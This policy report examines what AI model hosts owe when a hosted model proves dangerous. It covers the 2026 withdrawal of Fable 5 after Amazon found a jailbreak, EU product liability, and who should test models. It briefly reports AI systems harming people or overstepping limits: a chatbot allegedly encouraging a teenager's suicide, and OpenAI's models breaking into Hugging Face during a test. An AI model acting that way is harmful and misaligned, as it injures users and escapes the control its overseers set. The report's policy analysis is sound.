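- Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This clearly covers a hub, but it is less clear whether it covers a reseller that only processes prompts.
- US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. AWS scans images on Bedrock for such material.
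- EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to report significant security incidents that affect their own services.

None of these would normally cover a model that starts giving dangerous medical advice.

Published contracts fill little of this gap. Google's addendum lets Google review prompts but does not require it to tell the developer or other customers about a new failure. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service itself and customers responsible for the security they build. A jailbreak that works on every customer's copy of a model does not clearly belong to either category. Contracts between cloud companies and developers may go further, but they are mostly confidential.

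In the best-known case, a host reported a problem with a model to both the developer and the government. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing it in the week of its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding in a call with White House officials and then spoke to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

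The companies and officials disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

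Hosts and developers had no agreed way to settle this. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A host could use such a score to decide whether to add a new filter or withdraw the model entirely.

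### Steps in a withdrawal

A host that decides to withdraw a model should take these steps, in roughly this order:

1. Save the files, settings and relevant logs before deleting anything.
2. Stop new deployments and downloads, including those through other regions, older names and routers.
3. Decide what existing customers may keep using. If the danger is severe, cut everyone off. If it is limited, a filter or a cap on requests may be enough during a notice period.
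4. Tell customers which version is affected, what it does wrong and when access will end.
5. Offer a replacement, but let customers choose when to switch. If a reseller silently sent the symptom app's requests to another model, patients would get advice from a model that nobody had tested in the app.
6. Find the copies and derived models that the host controls, such as quantised versions and customers' fine-tuned ones, and test whether they have the same fault.

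Hosts usually give long notice when they retire a model for commercial reasons. In *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promises to keep the model available until at least June 2027 and to give at least six months' warning before withdrawing it. In an emergency, however, customers may get no warning.

### The export-control action of June 2026

The US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted customers. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost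 access by about 10 p.m.

The order was addressed to Anthropic. AWS acted on Anthropic's request to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Other Claude models stayed available. The models were also withdrawn from Microsoft's services, according to The State of AI, which reports that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Customers with enterprise contracts lost access too.

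Customers also had to find every place where they used the models, and each product built on Fable 5 needed a replacement for it that evening. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that such controls could cover internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests automatically, as well as people who log in.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on AWS's Bedrock service on 1 July.

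The restored service had the same name but behaved differently because Anthropic had added a classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to repeat at least some of those tests in July.

### Removal from a hub

The cloud platforms could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because nobody else had the weights. A hub cannot withdraw an open-weight model this way because saved copies keep working after the hub removes it. If a hub removed a model as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b after three days, people and automated systems would already have downloaded it roughly 300,000 times.

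Removing a model can disrupt legitimate users more than people who misuse it, because software that fetches the model from the hub each time it starts will stop working, while saved copies will still run. The effect on derived models depends on whether they need the original weights. A small add-on needs them to run, so removal makes the add-on harder for new users to use, but a complete fine-tuned or quantised version works without them.

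A hub can still make a dangerous model harder to find and warn people who have it. It can replace the model's page with a notice that gives the reason for removal and the files' hashes, so downloaders can check their copies. It can message people who downloaded the model while logged in, and follow links between models to find declared derivatives. Blocking uploads with the same hash stops only exact copies. Under the Digital Services Act, the hub must give the uploader its reasons if it removes a model as illegal or against its rules.

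The hub should normally keep a private copy of the model as evidence, unless possessing it is itself a crime, as it is in the UK for an image generator made to produce child abuse material.

### Records that a host should keep

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, under an article quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). Most hosted models are not high-risk systems, so their hosts largely decide for themselves what to record. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends that incident records identify what led to a harmful decision, such as a tool's output or a model update, and that companies be able to audit each return to an earlier version. An outsider could judge most hosts' conduct from these records:

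- the hashes, settings and filters of each version the host offered, with dates
- the tests it ran before listing and after each change, including failures
- each warning it received, when a person first read it, and what that person decided
- for hosted models, the relevant prompts and answers, saved before routine deletion
- the suspected cause of the incident, and the evidence for it
- the notices it sent to the developer, customers and authorities, with times
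- when it stopped new deployments, when it ended existing access, and which copies and derivatives it knew about
- for a model it restored, what had changed and who had tested the new version.

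## Contracts, liability and the dispute over who should test

When no law requires a host to test a model, contracts usually determine who pays for harm that a test might have prevented, and most pass the cost to the customer.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

A supplier can limit its risk with a warranty disclaimer, disclaiming any promise about the product's quality. It can also set acceptable-use terms, so that a customer who breaks them cannot easily blame the supplier. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a third party sues.

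The Apache License 2.0, which OpenAI uses for gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba has used for many Qwen models, supplies the work "as is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. Anyone who uses or redistributes the work is solely responsible for deciding whether doing so is appropriate. A host may sell its own warranty on an Apache-licensed model, but it must then indemnify the original contributors against any liability that results.

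Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License (2024) has similar disclaimers and an acceptable-use policy. It also requires anyone who uses or distributes the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use or distribution. On this wording, a hub that only offers the files must indemnify Meta too.

Paying customers can get more protection, but mainly for copyright. In 2023 Microsoft extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to customers using OpenAI's models on Azure, promising to defend them if someone sued for infringement over a model's output. In return, customers had to keep certain filters on, test their applications for copied material, and keep a report of the results to give Microsoft if a claim arose. The commitment did not cover injuries caused by dangerous advice.

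A safety indemnity could work the same way, with the host paying if the customer had run agreed tests. Suppliers seldom offer one, probably because they cannot predict what customers will build. Copying is easier to insure against because it depends largely on the training data and a filter can catch much of it.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, such clauses will soon offer less protection. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under national laws based on it, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

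Under the directive, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Discrimination alone is not covered either, so a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejected would have to claim under another law.

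Several kinds of company can be liable:

- the product's manufacturer, which includes any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product
- the maker of a defective component, if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it
- the importer or EU representative of a manufacturer based outside the EU
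- a distributor that fails, within a month of the injured person's request, to name a liable company in the EU or its own supplier.

An online platform where consumers buy from traders has the same duty as a distributor if an average consumer would think the platform itself was supplying the product.

These rules cover some hosts that the AI Act's model rules do not. A platform that renames someone else's model may not be its provider under the AI Act, but it can be liable as the manufacturer under the directive. The directive also has a different test for a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could meet this test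 even if it used a tiny fraction of the original training compute.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it normally doesn't cover a hobbyist's fine-tuned model. A free model from Alibaba is a harder case, because Alibaba also sells access to its models and the directive covers products that businesses give away. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), a software developer in Austria, considers a similar question about free tools on a company's website and suspects, but is not certain, that the business context matters more than the price.

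It is also unsettled whether weights alone count as software. The EU directive's recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. Weights do nothing until a program runs them, but they then largely determine what the product does. A court would probably treat them as at least a component, since components can be intangible.

### National laws

Each EU country must pass its own law to put the directive into effect. In August, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) also reports that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Denmark plans to keep a rule that a distributor must prove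 it did not make a defective product dangerous, which could matter to a hub with Danish users.

Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, and the older national rules continue to apply.

### A worked case

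Suppose that in 2027 a German company launches the symptom app, which runs on a fine-tuned Qwen model the company downloaded free from a hub. A man types that he has chest pain, and the app tells him to rest. He has a heart attack, and the delay in treatment leaves him with permanent damage. He sues under the new German law.

| Company | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Integrator | Liable as manufacturer, even if the defect was in the model |
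| Group that fine-tuned the model | Outside the directive if it acted non-commercially; otherwise liable if its version was defective |
| Alibaba | Liable only if its release was commercial and the original model had the defect |
| Hub | Probably not liable |
| Reseller, if the app had used one | Probably liable if the version it served was defective |

The integrator cannot avoid liability by blaming the people who made the model. A warning that the app does not give medical advice does not make a defective app safe either. If several companies are liable, the man can recover the full amount from any of them.

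Alibaba can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the original model. Its own tests from that time would be the best evidence. The hub benefits because the man already knows who made the app. If he had downloaded the model himself, he could have asked the hub who supplied it, and a hub that allows anonymous uploads might have no useful answer. A commercial hub therefore has a reason to record who its uploaders are, although a court might not treat it as a distributor.

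A reseller would be more exposed to liability than the hub. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and a reseller running the app's model provides such a service. If the reseller switched to a more heavily quantised copy after the app's launch, and that copy caused the injury, the integrator could not argue that the defect arose later, because it had agreed to the service. The reseller would be very unlikely to succeed with that argument either, because it controlled the change.

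The integrator might argue that its app only gave the man information, which is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed wrong advice on treating pain with grated horseradish. The case gives this argument some support, but the new directive expressly covers AI systems, and the man would be complaining that the app handled emergencies badly rather than about the wording of one answer.

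### How missing tests affect proof

If the man presents a plausible case, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence, including test results. If the integrator refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. An integrator that ran no tests has no results to disclose, so the lack of tests does not by itself create this presumption. It can still weaken the integrator's defence in other ways.

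The court must also presume a defect if the app did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the app is a high-risk system and the AI Act's rules for such systems apply by then, failure to run the required tests could be enough to trigger this presumption.

Even without such a rule, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult for the man and he shows that they are likely. Suppose his expert sends the app 300 descriptions of chest pain and the app fails to recommend an ambulance in 12 cases. The true failure rate is probably between 2% and 7%. The integrator can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the expert's messages were unrealistic or that the app's model had changed since the injury. It would struggle to do either without test records and a note of which version answered the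 man.

A company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, even if the company did not have it, so the defence would not cover a failure that 300 messages can reveal. This gives companies a reason to test, whereas under California's ban on *knowingly* distributing unmarked generators, a hub may be legally safer if it never checks.

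Once the man has his compensation, the integrator can try to recover money from the other companies under national law, and contracts matter again at this stage. An Apache licence would make a claim against the developer difficult, and an integrator can agree in advance not to pursue a small software company. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their supply contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim. The basic right to compensation lasts ten years from when the product reached the market, so a host that deletes its test records after a year may lose its best evidence.

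### Section 230 and the Character.AI case

Under American law, hosts can more easily argue that they are not responsible. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An open hub has a good argument that an uploaded model is such information, and that leaving it online is a publisher's decision. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a hub should not lose protection by moderating.

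A reseller has a weaker argument for protection under Section 230 because its own machines generate the harmful answer, and the law does not protect a service from liability for information it helped to create or develop, even in part. No American appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to either kind of host.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes how plaintiffs in social media addiction lawsuits challenged endless feeds, notifications and missing age checks instead of users' posts. It presents *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot.

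Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him. Google did not run the app, but lawyers for Garcia and other families argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google. The founders had worked on Google's LaMDA model before they left in 2021, and Google later rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Fortune (2026).

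Part of the case against Google relied on the rule for component suppliers. In many states, a supplier is liable if its component is defective. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Google replied that it had never "had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's models, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported.

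In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue, including the component claim against Google. The judge held that the app could be a product so far as the alleged defects were in its design and not in the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

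eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* calls this and related settlements the first major legal accountability for AI companies over harm to teenagers' mental health. That is true of the pressure on the companies, but no court found Google liable. At that early stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

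If other courts follow it, a host's risk will depend on how closely it works with its customers. A cloud company that only lists a general model for anyone to use has participated little in the design of a particular app, but one whose engineers help a customer fine-tune the model and choose its filters may have participated a good deal. Hosts would do better to record who decided what and which tests each company ran than to give customers less help with safety.

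Legislators have paid more attention to companies that modify models than to those that host them. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A reseller that quantised a model therefore could not use this defence, though it could still dispute that its version caused the harm.

Garcia (2025) testified in the US Senate in September 2025, and later that month Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and make a company that deploys someone else's system liable as a developer if the company substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill does not appear to have become law, and no American ruling from 2026 appears to settle what a host owes to people injured by a third party's model.

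### Liability as a substitute for a duty to test

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish preventing harm from stopping it, correcting it or compensating for it afterwards. Liability law mainly compensates for harm. It encourages testing only if companies expect victims to sue, prove their case and find a defendant who can pay.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full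 rulebook, parts of which do not yet apply.

Kokalari's reply is weak for most hosted models, because the AI Act does not require anyone to run a safety evaluation on them. But van Sparrentak's comparison also overlooks how much the new Product Liability Directive does, since it treats software that injures someone much like a charger. The main gaps are harms outside the directive. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, for example, the victim was a company, and the directive compensates only people. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility among developers, suppliers and users in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

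### Who should test

People who want more testing disagree about which party should do it. The table compares the four main options.

| Who tests | Duplicated work | Effect on small hubs and open research | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little | Costly for small developers; little effect on hubs | Later versions, and developers that do not cooperate |
| Host | High for capability tests, lower for tests of each served version | Severe if the duty covers every upload | Use in a particular product |
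| Integrator | High, since each customer repeats basic tests | Little | Small companies without expertise; people who use models directly |
| Public evaluator | Little | Helpful, if it publishes results | Speed and capacity |

Partnership on AI assigns most of the testing work to the developer, and the AI Act does the same for models with systemic risk. The developer knows the training data and can still withhold the weights, and every host can use the results of its capability tests. But developers assess their own models, and some publish nothing. Z.ai, for example, published nothing on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities. Developers also cannot test versions that other people make later. Requiring expensive tests from every developer would stop many academic groups from publishing low-risk models, so the duty should apply only above a capability threshold.

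The argument for making hosts test models is that a few hubs control access to millions of models and can refuse to list one. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe hubs as operating in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" and suggest how hubs could become a careful and proportionate point of control, but they do not propose that hubs test every model.

In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face. A graduate student tried it four times with harmless tweets and got a racial slur once and an antisemitic conspiracy theory once. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed to keep the model online with more disclaimers and without its demonstration page, but staff eventually blocked access completely. Four prompts were enough to identify the problem, but deciding what to do about it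 took longer because Hugging Face had no policy for such cases.

A duty to test every upload would favour the largest companies. A university hub with as many models as Microsoft's Foundry would have to do the same testing on a much smaller budget. Many such hubs would close or accept models only from known companies, and researchers would lose access to unusual models. A duty on companies that run models for paying customers would be easier to justify, because these companies earn money from each request and can test the version they serve.

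Microsoft leaves most testing to integrators, at least for models it does not sell directly. Integrators know their users and can tell whether an answer is dangerous in context. But integrators on the same service would repeat one another's basic tests, and a three-person company may not know how to run them. CERRE argues that responsibility should fall on the actors best placed to manage risk. That principle supports making integrators test their products, but not making them check a reseller's unannounced changes.

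A public evaluator could run the tests that are most expensive and least dependent on the customer. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a compulsory federal programme of this kind for the most advanced systems in September 2025. CAISI and UK AISI already do some of this testing voluntarily. Their results are more credible than a developer's own and cost small hubs nothing. But they can come too late for a listing decision, as with GLM-5.3, and no public body could test every upload to a large hub. A government evaluator may also face political pressure over foreign models, so it should publish its methods and let others repeat the tests.

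Hosts could pay for faster work. If a thorough capability evaluation cost $200,000 and 16 hosts of the same model shared it, each would pay $12,500. Separate evaluations would cost $3.2 million in total and mostly repeat each other.
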